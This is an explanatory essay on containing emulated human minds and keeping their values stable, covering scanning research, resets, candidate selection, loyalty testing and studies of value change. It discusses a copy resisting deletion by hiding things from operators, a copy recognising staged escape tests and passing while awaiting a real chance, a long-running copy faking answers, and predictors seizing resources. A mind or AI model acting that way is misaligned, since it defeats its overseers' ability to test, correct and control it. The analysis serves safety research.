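# Keeping emulated human minds contained and their values stable

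## Emulated minds and the reasons for containing them

A whole brain emulation, or upload, is a computer program that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has made one of a human, and researchers are still working towards the first faithful emulations of worms and flies, but there is already a literature on the safety of human emulations. Anyone who had an emulation could copy it, speed it up and restart it from an earlier moment, and nobody knows how living that way would affect the emulated person's values. Containment means limiting how long an emulation runs and what it can see, send and change.

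*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, following Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008). A simulation matches a brain's outputs, while an emulation matches them by running the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail. An emulation should therefore behave like the original for the same reasons.

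To make an emulated mind, researchers would scan a brain, model it and run the model. For the scan, they fix the brain chemically after death, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick and image each section, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from section to section and people correct its mistakes, producing a map of the connections between neurons, called a connectome. The model adds equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs, a strength for each connection, and rules for how connections change with experience. When the model runs, a simulated body and surroundings provide its sensory input and carry out its movements. Known scanning methods destroy the brain, so the person does not survive.

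Unlike a mind in a body, an emulated mind can be copied as a file, so an operator can turn one researcher into ten. The operator can also store the complete mind as it is at one moment (a saved state) and start identical copies from it years later. On faster hardware, the emulation goes through more subjective time, or time as it experiences it, in each hour of clock time. Anyone with access to the file, possibly including the emulation itself, can also alter the mind directly.

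Early emulations would have less of this freedom than fiction suggests. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 forum essay written with an AI model's help, gives rough estimates. One emulation at human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 high-end graphics chips, at about $40,000 an hour, and could reach perhaps five times human speed before communication between the chips became the limit. The state of its connections would fill three to five petabytes (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes). If these estimates are roughly right, saving and restoring a mind would be cheaper than running it. At the essay's storage price, keeping a saved state for a month would cost about as much as running the emulation for two hours.

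### Flies, mice and the distance to a person

The largest connectome by number of neurons is that of a male fruit fly. It covers the brain and nerve cord and contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced it on 3 September 2026 in *A connectomics milestone*, where they describe modelling the 86 billion neurons of a human brain as "out of reach".

A connectome alone is not enough to simulate a brain. It gives the number of connections between two neurons but, as Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, omits the exact strength and delay of each connection and the electrical properties of each cell. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues worked around this gap using an earlier map of about 140,000 neurons. They gave every neuron identical properties and scaled all the connections by one constant, which they found by trial and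 error. The model still reproduced parts of the fly's feeding and grooming circuits. Another 2024 model covers 64 types of neuron in the fly's visual system, and Michigan Public (2024) reported that it predicted how neurons had responded in real flies that saw the same video clips. Wiring evidently accounts for much of what a fly does. It is doubtful that the same holds for people because, as Mineault points out, fly brains differ little between individuals, while learning plays a larger role in the mammalian cortex.

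Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, announced on 8 March that his company, Eon Systems, had used the fly connectome to control a simulated body with "91% behavior accuracy". The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), followed two days later and does not explain the 91% figure. It describes a system assembled from published parts. A real fly has over a thousand descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon's system used a few of them to steer controllers that engineers had already trained to imitate a fly's movements. The team set by hand how strongly each neuron affected variables such as turning speed. Activity in the visual system had little influence on the simulated fly's behavior, and learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger were largely missing.

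Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team replied with *The digital sphinx*, a preprint in which they connected the wiring of a nematode worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly body. They trained a network between the two by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for getting closer to a target behaviour, and the fly walked. The preprint's peer reviewers agreed with its criticism of the upload claim but found its own evidence weak. The team had not tried a randomly wired network in place of the worm's, and one reviewer said that worm circuits produce rhythms that could help with walking. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded that the company's model is "not a full blown copy of a fly". According to the same article, Eon trained its fly by reinforcement learning, whereas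 Eon's own account describes imitation.

Either way, Eon's own description contradicts the claim of an upload. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that an upload must carry the memories or connection strengths of one individual, and that a model without them is generic. This test matters more for people than for flies. The episode is also relevant to containment, because a well-made body produced convincing behaviour even with the wrong animal's nervous system. Fluent speech might likewise make a human emulation convincing even if its values had come out wrong.

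Estimates of the cost and time needed to map the mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, have fallen quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse connectome would require $200–300 million for imaging and a further $7–21 billion for human proofreading, with up to 17 years of work. Max Schons, who cites these figures in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, now thinks about five years and $100 million would be enough. He credits methods that swell the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve it, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and software that does most of the proofreading. His figures are a projection, he wants the field to grow, and no mouse connectome exists yet.

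The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of single connections is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, and Zanichelli and colleagues count only 104 fully proofread neurons in it. They estimate that reconstructing larval zebrafish neurons recently cost roughly $100 each. At that price, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Computing power is less of an obstacle. In 2024 a group at Fudan University used 14,000 graphics chips to simulate 86 billion simplified neurons for about five minutes of brain time, at 1/120th of real speed. But the group had to extrapolate the wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth as many connections as a real one has. Schons expects a human brain on a computer within "the next few decades".

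Most of these models leave out the rules by which experience changes connections between neurons, so they have, in effect, frozen weights. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, such an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could form no new memories. It could not drift through learning or do a week's research, so the containment problem begins with emulations that can learn.

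### Why a decent person's copy may not be safe

Scientists want brain emulations to understand the brain and test treatments. Emulations also interest people in AI safety because research on making powerful AI systems safe may have to happen quickly, and few people are both able and trusted to do it. Proponents think that copying those few people and running the copies fast would provide a large staff with recognisably human values. One such plan is to upload alignment researchers.

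The most direct objection is that emulations would arrive too late to help. The forum essay argues that AI systems able to do the same work for far less money will probably exist before the first human emulation. Emulations would then be useful only for tasks that specifically need a human, or if a worldwide halt to AI development allowed time to build them first. This is a forecast, though nothing in the state of the technology contradicts it. The essay also questions whether even a perfect copy of a person would stay trustworthy in circumstances so unlike any that people have experienced, an objection that applies regardless of when emulations arrive.

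Some of the danger in an emulated mind comes from the person it copies. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) point out that a faithful copy of a human brain reproduces its biases and susceptibility to manipulation along with its strengths, and that choosing an exemplary person does not eliminate this problem. Even if the person really is decent, the copy can still go wrong in four ways.

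The copy may be faulty because the scan missed a molecule that matters or the model has the rules of learning slightly wrong. No emulation exists to study, so the evidence comes by analogy from ordinary people. Common antidepressants alter emotional processing, benzodiazepines impair the formation of memories, and a small variation in a single gene measurably affects cognitive style. Yet people who have lost large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The forum essay concludes from this contrast that an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules would be coherent and recognisable, but with a changed personality. This fault could be hard to detect, because the copy would probably pass a short interview.

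An emulated mind may undergo value drift, a change in what it cares about that its earlier self would not endorse on reflection. This excludes ordinary growth, such as a researcher becoming more patient with colleagues, which she would have welcomed. Even a perfect copy can drift, because it copies the original's ability to learn. Mineault and colleagues note that identical twins share their genes but can still live very different lives. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes an upload's situation as extreme because the upload is both very powerful and cut off from the rest of humanity. No study of human beings covers that combination.

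An idea may corrupt an emulated mind. Corruption is value drift that is caused by a particular input or idea and may spread from one copy to others. People often meet persuasive bad ideas, but friends, sleep and other people's arguments often weaken the ideas' influence. An isolated mind has less of that protection. An argument that persuades one copy will also probably persuade every copy from the same saved state, since they all start with the same weaknesses. This last point is an inference from how copying works, and nobody has observed it.

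Finally, an emulation's interests may differ from the original person's even if its character stays the same. For example, a volunteer might agree before the scan that operators may delete her copies after a week. A copy would remember agreeing, but she would now be the one facing deletion. Even a kind and honest person could object to that and start hiding things from the operators.

### The Monday researcher

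An example shows how containment would guard against these failures. Suppose a mathematician has agreed to be scanned, and her saved state dates from a Monday morning when she was rested and in good spirits. Every Monday the operators start a new copy from this same saved state. The copy finds herself in a simulated office with a problem to work on and a folder of notes in her own style. She works until Friday evening and adds her results to the folder, and then the operators end the program.

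Monday to Friday is one run. A reset ends the run and restores the earlier saved state, which erases everything she learned that week except what she wrote down. The folder is the archive, the written record that passes from one run to the next. After a year it holds fifty-two weeks of work, though no copy has lived through more than one of those weeks. At five times human speed, each working week would take one day of real time.

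The reset can't fix a faulty copy, because the fault comes back every Monday. It helps a good deal against drift. If by Thursday she has begun to skip checking her proofs because she now cares more about finishing than about being right, and her Monday self would be ashamed of this, Friday's reset removes the change. But if she has picked up a clever argument that the operators are her enemies and written it into the folder, the next copy will read it on Monday. The reset has then removed only the copy that wrote the note, and the archive can corrupt later copies.

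Some of what she learns will not go into the folder. After five days with a new kind of equation, she may have a feel for which approaches will fail but be unable to say how she knows. This is tacit knowledge, which is skill or understanding that a person cannot fully put into words. The operators could keep it by saving a new snapshot of her on Friday evening and starting the next run from that. The snapshot would also keep any change in her values, including the carelessness about proofs.

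The rest of her containment comes from how the office is set up. It has no internet connection, people read her messages before anyone acts on them, and she cannot edit the program she runs on. Each of these limits reduces the useful work she can do.

### Emulations and imitated persons

Many of the people who have proposed containment schemes were thinking of an imitated person rather than a scanned brain. An imitated person is a learning system's prediction of what a certain person would do or write. Such a system learns from records of behaviour, and Zanichelli and colleagues call it a simulation. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary, which may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary does not mention, the model will most likely make one up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine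 the state of the brain that wrote it. An emulation would have the memory, or would report that it had none.

The Monday arrangement works for either kind of mind. An operator can ask a learning system to predict what the mathematician would write in a week with that folder in front of her, then start the next prediction from the same point. The two kinds of mind raise only some of the same problems.

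| Problem | Emulation from a scan | Imitated person |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the copy | Missing molecular detail, wrong learning rules | Invented memories, failure in situations unlike the training data |
| Drift and corruption | The copy changes with what it lives through | A good prediction follows the person's changes |
| Tacit knowledge at a reset | Lost | Lost, if the prediction captured it at all |
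| Interests of its own | Likely, if the copy is faithful | It may protest as she would; whether anyone is protesting is less clear |
| Death of the original | Yes, with known methods | No |
| Hijacking from inside the predictor | No counterpart | Disputed |

The dispute about hijacking starts from a simple argument for safety. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. A system that did both would be a very bad imitation of a person, so training it to imitate well makes catastrophe less likely. One counterargument, which they trace to Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that excellent prediction requires choosing what to attend to. Some subroutine must make those choices with accuracy as its goal, and it could achieve almost any goal better if it first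 took control of the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter answer that the subroutine's choices have only ever had effects inside the computation. A model of the world in which the choices have only these effects fits all the evidence and is simpler than one in which they also affect the outside world, so the subroutine would have no reason to consider outside effects.

The answer is plausible, but it rests on a claim about which hypotheses would be simple for a learning system, which the paper supports by argument alone. It also concerns extinction, a narrower problem than keeping someone's values stable. Suppose ten years alone in an office would make the mathematician bitter and secretive. A system that accurately predicts her over those ten years will produce bitter and secretive work, even without a hijacker. Limiting the length of a run is as important for preventing that failure in such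 a system as it is for an emulation.

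## Choosing the person and testing the copy

Resetting an emulation cannot remove a flaw that the person already had on the day of the scan. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that a single uploaded brain could become a vast population, so whoever chooses the person also chooses the character of that population.

### Who should go first

In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) give detailed criteria for choosing the first person to upload. They drew partly on how people were chosen for other risky firsts, including the early American astronauts, the donors to the Human Genome Project and the first patients to receive animal tissue. Their candidate is a volunteer between 21 and 65 who does research well and understands the dangers of AI. They value a talent for finding good problems above a talent for solving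 them, because they expect software to supply problem-solving ability more easily. They judge character using a standard list of ten basic human values, and want someone who cares about the welfare of all people and has little interest in power or tradition. The person should also dislike conflict and have been content with life for a long time, which is the closest the list comes to a measure of mental resilience.

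The proposed screening would exclude anyone with a serious brain injury, a degenerative brain disease, a conviction for violence or one of several psychiatric diagnoses. It would also exclude the project's own staff and their relatives, who might feel pressure to volunteer. Screening would start with a widely advertised application and continue with long, deliberately tedious personality tests. The remaining applicants would then live with the research team for as long as the budget allowed, which would give them time to change their minds.

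Nobody has shown that these traits predict how a person would behave as an emulation. The criteria are based on analogy and on studies of values and happiness in ordinary people. Choosing someone who dislikes conflict is also questionable, because she might not report that another copy of herself was going wrong. Feygin and colleagues hope that applicants will behave naturally while living together, but they may not, because they will know who is watching and why.

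In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson imagines an economy run by emulations. Reviewing the book at Econlib in 2016, the economist Bryan Caplan suggested that employers who could copy a tiny, hand-picked sample of humanity would choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. Hanson answered in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that employers would select for productivity, and that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. Docility would be a poor criterion for containment anyway, because a person who obeys whoever is in charge would also obey a thief who stole the file.

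The candidate's attitude to copying and deletion matters as much as her temperament. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects the best candidates to combine productivity with suitable values and views on personal identity. Someone who thinks survival is a matter of psychological continuity may regard being deleted and restarted from last night's copy as no worse than forgetting an evening out. Someone with a narrower view of survival might still accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier accepts death. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third leaned towards saying that the person survives, and slightly fewer towards saying that she dies. He notes that the survey asked about a single successor, not coexisting copies.

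A volunteer who is enthusiastic about emulation before the scan may still, as a copy, object to being deleted. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) reports a survey of people who work on preserving the dying for possible revival. One respondent argued that a faithful emulation of somebody enthusiastic about emulation would, by definition, still be enthusiastic. That is true when the copy first starts. But someone who sees emulation as a way to survive wants to go on living, and some proponents believe that each copy immediately becomes a distinct person whose deletion is a death. Interviewers should therefore ask about copying and deletion separately.

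### Upload sufficiency

Cole Wyeth makes two optimistic claims in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*. Weak upload sufficiency is the claim that a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original. Wyeth is confident of this, and expects that an emulation of a randomly chosen, psychologically normal person would protect its original and try to improve her life if it gained control of the whole world, provided its own basic needs were met. Strong upload sufficiency is the claim that near-perfect alignment is possible, so that the emulation acts as an agent for what the original wanted before the upload. He thinks this is roughly true of some people, such as those with a strong sentimental attachment to their originals, and false of others.

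His main evidence is introspection, as he does not believe he would scheme against his own original. But he allows that torture could turn almost any emulation against its original, and that an emulation running 10,000 times faster than everything around it might go insane. He also suspects that over long periods even a nearly perfect alignment would decay into the weak kind or worse.

Weak sufficiency would protect very few people. Known scanning methods kill the original, so there may be nobody left for the copy to care about in this special way, and everyone else's safety would depend on how the copy feels about strangers. Roger Dearnaley made this point in an earlier essay, *3. Uploading*. He argues that having human desires is very different from being devoted to other people's desires, and that if humans were aligned with one another, they would never have needed locks. He adds that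 power corrupts, as very few autocrats have served their citizens well, and he thinks even a very moral person with superhuman abilities might become a meddling dictator.

Dearnaley is right that a faithful copy of a selfish person is a selfish copy, and Wyeth does not really dispute it. When a reader described an amoral chief executive whose upload would be dangerous, Wyeth replied that other emulations would have to band together against such people. Dearnaley's argument from power is weaker. He concedes that autocrats may be a biased sample, and people who seize countries probably differ from people who pass a long screening for kindness. Containment also denies the mathematician in her simulated office the power that Dearnaley fears, but it makes her surroundings stranger. Her conduct in ordinary life is weak evidence of how she would behave alone in a simulation that the operators will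 end on Friday, so the only way to find out would be to watch the copies.

### Tests that a restart makes possible

Careful selection is wasted if the copy does not resemble the person selected. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, warns that the first useful emulations might be closer to brain-damaged amnesiacs, whom developers had altered bit by bit to improve their performance. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Faithful simulation*, considers a simulation adequate if using it in place of the original gives almost the same expected value. By this standard, a copy could pass with a changed taste in food but fail with a slightly weaker conscience. Because the original would be dead, the operators could not compare the two side by side. They would have to record her answers and decisions beforehand, on many different days, to learn how much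 she normally varies.

Once the operators trusted the copy's fidelity, they could test its loyalties. Shulman proposed in 2010 that they put copies of one saved state through exhaustive psychological testing and staged situations while observing the emulation software directly. They could then start any number of copies with the motives they had tested. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon likewise describes testing someone, restarting her from the beginning and testing her again before giving her a carefully limited role.

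Restarting the copy prevents it from remembering earlier tests, a common problem in psychological testing. The operators could ask fifty fresh copies of the mathematician the same question, each in a different wording. If her answer changed with the wording, it wasn't a settled conviction.

The operators would stage a temptation. The mathematician might discover that her office computer has a working internet connection, or that somebody's mistake has given her access to her own program. The operators would record whether she reports this, ignores it or uses it. If she uses it, they could replay the scene with one detail changed to find out what led her to do so.

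Inspecting the software would let the operators record every simulated neuron, but no one knows how a brain represents loyalty, so they would not know what to look for. They could instead ask some copies to lie about trivial matters and others to tell the truth. If the recordings differed consistently, the operators could look for the same difference when they asked about her intentions. The comparison would at least come from the brain under test rather than an average of other people's. But a lie she tells on request may look quite different from one she tells to avoid deletion.

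A saved state also lets the operators check directly for value drift. Suppose one copy of the mathematician has worked for a year without a reset. The operators start several fresh copies from her starting state, then give them and the long-running copy the same decisions to make in separate rooms. The differences among the fresh copies show how much her answers vary by chance. Any larger difference between them and the long-running copy must come from the year's experience. Some of that difference will be ordinary learning, so a fresh copy hears the reasons for each change and says whether she approves.

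With a saved state, the operators could ask the earlier self whether it endorses the way its values later changed. This comes close to measuring value drift, and it would also help with a disagreement in the comments on Wyeth's essay. Wyeth says that people usually endorse the way their values change. A commenter replies that this is mostly because they already hold the new values when they are asked, which would not be true of the earlier self.

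However, the comparison can miss a lot. If the saved state already contains a fault, the old and new copies will share it and agree with each other. The long-running copy also remembers being the fresh one, so she is best placed to fake the fresh copy's answers. If she explains her reasons persuasively, she may also change the fresh copy's values, so the operators should not put a fresh copy to work after it has served as a judge.

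### When the copy suspects a test

Feygin and colleagues would prefer to upload AI safety researchers, but these are the people most likely to recognise a staged temptation. A mathematician with that background who finds an unexplained internet connection will probably guess that the testers put it there. She then reports it whether she is honest or is waiting for a better chance to escape, so her report doesn't reveal her intentions.

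How much this weakens the test depends on how often a disloyal copy sees through it. Suppose the operators initially think there is a 10% chance that she is disloyal, and that a loyal copy always passes. If a disloyal copy would see through the test one time in ten and otherwise fail it, a pass lowers their estimate to about 1%. If she would see through it nine times in ten, a pass lowers it only to about 9%. Repeating the test on fresh copies may not help, because the clue that revealed the test to one copy will be there for the next.

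The operators' one advantage is that no copy remembers the earlier attempts, so they can replay a scene many times and remove whatever makes her ask whether it is real. This works only if she voices her suspicions. They can also stage so many temptations that real opportunities are rare among them. If 99 of every 100 apparent chances to escape are false and a copy cannot tell which, she will almost certainly give herself away by taking one. That would make her safer to employ, but the operators would still not know what she would do if she were sure a chance was real.

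### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Even if the copies pass every test and none of them was pretending, they could still fail on rare occasions. If each trial independently has a probability *p* of failure, the probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability drops to 5%. For 3,000 trials, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000), or about 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation.

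| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million runs at that rate | Cost of the trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | $12 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | $120 million |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | $1.2 billion |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | $120 billion |

The costs assume one-hour trials at the forum essay's rough price of $40,000 an hour. Trials that short cannot reveal a change that appears only after several days. Running the mathematician from Monday morning to Friday evening takes more than 100 hours, so 3,000 such trials would cost over $12 billion.

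A failure rate of 0.1% per run might be tolerable if failure means a badly checked proof. If it means an attempted escape, one emulated researcher run once a week would have about a 5% chance of at least one attempt in a year. With a hundred copies at work, the chance would be over 99%. Caplan makes a similar argument in another Econlib post (2016), writing that because emulations could live through years in a single day, a small risk of conflict in each of their generations becomes a very high risk within one human generation.

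The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the real work. If the program contains no randomness, identical copies in an identical scene will do the same thing 3,000 times, which amounts to one trial. The operators would have to vary the scenes or add random noise to the simulated neurons. Even then, they could test only the situations they had thought of.

### Many copies, one person

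Running more trials on copies of the same mind still tests only one person. In a third post, at Econlib (2016), Caplan describes how an employer might exploit this by making a few dozen copies, giving them life-or-death incentives to excel, and then holding all the other copies to what those few achieved. The method works because copies share the same abilities, but this also means that a hidden fault in one is present in all of them.

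Suppose one candidate in ten would betray the operators if she were certain that nobody could stop her, and no test can make her certain of this. If the operators test 3,000 copies of one candidate and every copy passes, there is still a 10% chance that she and all her copies would betray them if they were certain they could not be stopped.

Feygin and colleagues would prefer to upload several AI safety researchers at once, to reduce the danger from any one who goes rogue. They add that a varied group would give its members company and make emulations easier for the public to accept. Wyeth suggests emulating more than ten people once the technology has been shown to work, and eventually perhaps everyone.

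On the same one-in-ten assumption, a team of ten has a 65% chance of including a potential traitor, compared with 10% for a single person. But the chance that traitors form a majority is only about one in 7,000. A team is therefore safer than a single person if serious harm requires most of its members, but more dangerous if one member can cause it alone. To benefit from a team, the operators would have to require agreement between copies of different people before any important action.

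These figures hold only if the ten people are independent, which they might not be. Researchers from one small field who passed the same screening could easily share a blind spot. In a discussion with Wyeth about choosing the first uploads for philosophical competence, a commenter objected that such a group would have a far higher share of atheists than humanity does and that many people would oppose it. A varied team would also cost more, because each new person must be scanned, while another copy of someone already scanned needs only hardware. Operators who are short of money would therefore have a strong incentive to fill the team with copies of one person.

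## How a running mind's values change

An emulation that can learn will change as it works, however well the operators choose and test the person to be emulated. Some of these changes will affect its values, and some of those may be improvements, since people learn better values as well as worse ones. Anyone who wants to limit value drift therefore has to decide which changes count as drift.

### Learning or drift

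One test of a change in values, already part of the definition of value drift, is whether the earlier self would endorse it on reflection. Another is whether the later self endorses it. Her approval proves little, because she already holds the new values, but her disapproval would be informative, as when a gambler wishes he had never started. A change can also be judged by its cause alone. Evidence and argument are legitimate causes, while exhaustion, threats and edits to the software are not.

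These tests can give different results. Suppose the mathematician in the simulated office has never thought much about animals. Over a year she reads the research on pain in fish, checks the arguments and concludes that fishing is seriously wrong. A fresh copy from her starting state hears the reasons, finds them sentimental and says she would be embarrassed to become such a person. The change is drift if the earlier self is the judge, but the later self endorses it, and most people would say she got there by thinking the question through. Now suppose she asks the operators to adjust her software so that tedious proof-checking delights her. Her earlier and later selves both approve, but she didn't come to find proof-checking delightful by being persuaded of it.

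Siding with the earlier self can block moral progress. John Newton captained slave ships before he campaigned against the slave trade, and as a young captain he might well have rejected his later views. Adding the words "on reflection" reduces this problem a little, because the earlier self may come to agree if she has long enough to think. But by then she has gone through much the same change and is no longer an independent judge.

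Containment still gives operators a practical reason to prefer her verdict, because she is the one they tested. Once her values change, even for the better, the test results no longer describe the mind that is running.

### How much people change

The closest evidence comes from psychologists who question the same people about their values over many years. Many use Shalom Schwartz's scheme of ten basic types of value, including benevolence, security and power. The types form a circle, with conflicting values opposite each other. For example, people who care a great deal about power tend to care less about the welfare of all people. A common measure of change is rank-order stability, the correlation between people's scores at two dates. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same place relative to the others, and 0 if the early scores don't help predict the later ones.

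Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, from 2008 to 2020 and measured nine of the ten values in seven surveys. The correlation averaged 0.53 between consecutive surveys, which were one to three years apart, and was 0.44 over the full twelve years.

Much of the shortfall in those numbers is noise in the questionnaires. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) cites retests after only six weeks that correlated at 0.75, and few people's values can have changed much in that time. *Personality over time* (Replication Index, 2021), a review of nearly a century of such studies, removes the noise with a model in which the observed correlation after *t* years equals the reliability of the questionnaire multiplied by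 *r*ᵗ, where *r* is the true stability over one year. Two retests at different intervals are enough to work out both the reliability and *r*.

The review applies this to a study of engaged couples that began in the 1930s and used an older scale of values. Annual stability was between 0.96 for social values and 0.99 for religious ones. Leijen and colleagues' correlations for one year (0.532) and twelve years (0.441) give an annual stability of (0.441/0.532)^(1/11), or about 0.98, so the rates are similar in two very different groups of people. At 0.98 a year, the correlation would be about 0.82 after ten years.

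Operators would be running one particular person, though, and averages can hide large differences between people. Leijen and colleagues also compared each participant's own ordering of the values in 2008 and 2020. The average correlation was 0.61, but for a quarter of the participants it was below 0.47, and one person's order had almost completely reversed. Some of that spread must also be noise. The importance people gave to power, the value that matters most for containment, had the lowest rank-order stability over the twelve years, at 0.38. It also had the lowest stability between the first two surveys, which were a year apart, so people probably answer questions about power less consistently, rather than changing their feelings about it more.

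As people age, they also tend to care more about others and about order and tradition, and less about success and power. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, found this using two German panels, one of 1,209 highly educated peace activists over 18 years and the other of 19,566 people from the general population over 26 years. All the values they studied changed up to about age 40.

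This reassuring pattern may not carry over to an emulation. According to the theory that Smallenbroek and Stanciu use to interpret such findings, much of the change comes from the roles adults take on, such as parent or colleague, and the effort they put into them. The mathematician alone in her office has no children or neighbours, so if the theory is right, she has lost much of what makes people kinder as they get older.

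### Fifty years and more

Studies of personality cover longer periods than studies of values, but they are only indirect evidence about values because they measure traits such as conscientiousness and emotional stability, which are habits of thought and behaviour rather than ideals. *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) combined 152 longitudinal studies. The correlation between people's trait scores measured about seven years apart rose with age, from 0.31 in childhood to 0.64 at age 30, and levelled off at around 0.74 between 50 and 70.

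*Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) compared personality questionnaires that 1,795 Americans filled in as adolescents and again 50 years later. The correlation between the two was 0.31 after correction for measurement error. The average trait had moved by half a standard deviation, mostly towards greater maturity. On any given trait, between 20% and 60% of people had changed by more than measurement error could explain.

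Teachers in Scotland rated 1,208 pupils on six characteristics at about age 14. Sixty-three years later, 174 of those pupils rated themselves for Harris, Brett and colleagues' *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (2016). The simple correlations showed no significant stability, although a more complex model showed some in steadiness of mood. Damian and colleagues point out that the study used only six questions and that different people gave the ratings at each age. A teacher's rating might differ from the pupil's later rating of himself even if the pupil had not changed.

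| Study | Interval | Measure | Correlation, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leijen and colleagues | 12 years | Values | 0.44 |
| Engaged couples, in Replication Index | 20 years | Values | 0.32 to 0.60 |
| Damian and colleagues | 50 years | Personality | 0.23 |
| Harris and colleagues | 63 years | Personality, different raters | −0.05 to 0.12 |

The two longest studies began in adolescence, when people change fastest, so they probably overestimate how much a scanned adult would change. Slower change in adults is a reason to choose someone over 40. But that advantage might be lost in an emulation, which would keep only the brain. Nobody knows how much of older people's stability comes from their brains and how much from having settled into a job, a marriage and a circle of friends.

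### Why her own forecast is not enough

If the operators ask a candidate how she expects to change, they have some reason to doubt her answer. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) questioned more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked some how much they had changed in the past ten years and others how much they would change in the next ten. They then compared, for example, the forecasts of 30-year-olds with the memories of 40-year-olds, since both describe the same decade of life. At every age, people expected less change than those ten years older remembered. In one of the six studies, they asked 2,717 people about Schwartz's values and found the same gap, although it was smaller in older people.

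The memories could be wrong instead of the forecasts. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, complained that the finding relied on memory when it needed data on actual change. Quoidbach and colleagues did check against such data for personality, but not for values. They used a separate survey that had measured the personalities of 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. The agreement between the two measurements was 0.52, where a higher number means less change. Remembered change gave almost the same figure, 0.51, while predicted change gave 0.65. This is fairly good evidence that people underestimate how much their personalities will change, though the comparison uses different people and questionnaires.

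A candidate who sincerely promises that she will still care about the same things after decades of emulated life may therefore be making the common mistake of underestimating how much her values will change. Predicting this should also be harder than predicting what she will value in her forties, because nobody has lived as an emulation.

### What isolation does

In all these studies, people went on living among other people. The nearest comparisons for long isolation are simulated space missions and winters in Antarctica. In the Mars-500 experiment of 2010 and 2011, six men spent 520 days sealed in a mock spacecraft in Moscow. Mathias Basner and colleagues tracked the crew's sleep, mood and conflicts, and reported in 2014 that the men reacted very differently from one another. Two men accounted for 85% of the conflicts the crew reported, and one of them developed lasting insomnia and was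 often less alert as a result. Two others showed no disturbance or distress throughout.

Polar crews show a similar spread. People who winter in Antarctica often sleep badly, become irritable and struggle to concentrate. When Lawrence Palinkas and colleagues assessed 313 people who had wintered at American stations in the 1990s, about 5% met the criteria for a psychiatric disorder. Yet some come back feeling healthier and more capable than when they left.

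The monotony and the lack of new company would carry over to a virtual office. So would the differences between individuals, which suggests that a trial in isolation would be a better guide to a candidate than her personality scores. Bad sleep and lack of daylight need not carry over, since the operators control sleep and lighting. But unlike the mathematician, the crews had each other, knew when they were going home, and had been screened to remove the people most likely to break down. Basner's team also measured mood and behaviour rather than values, and a person can be miserable for a year and still care just as much about honesty. The isolation studies are therefore better evidence that a lone emulation might become unwell than that it would become disloyal.

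### Causes that only an emulation would face

Speed would make the isolation worse. An emulation running 100 times faster than the people around it would experience an operator's ten-second remark as lasting nearly 17 minutes, and would wait more than a month if the operator went home for eight hours. Conversation would hardly be possible. Copies of the emulation running at the same speed could keep it company, but they would share its blind spots. It would also have decades to revise its opinions while everyone who might object to them aged only a few months.

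An emulation need not get hungry, fall ill or grow old. According to Schwartz's theory, people's values are ways of coping with a limited set of needs, including those of the body and of life in groups. If some of these needs disappear, the values that serve them might weaken. For instance, an emulated woman who cannot be hurt may care less about security, and may gradually find it harder to sympathise with people who can. The theory doesn't predict the direction or size of such a change, and nobody has studied people without bodily needs. The operators could simulate hunger and tiredness to keep her life familiar, but she would then work fewer hours, which gives them a motive to switch tiredness off.

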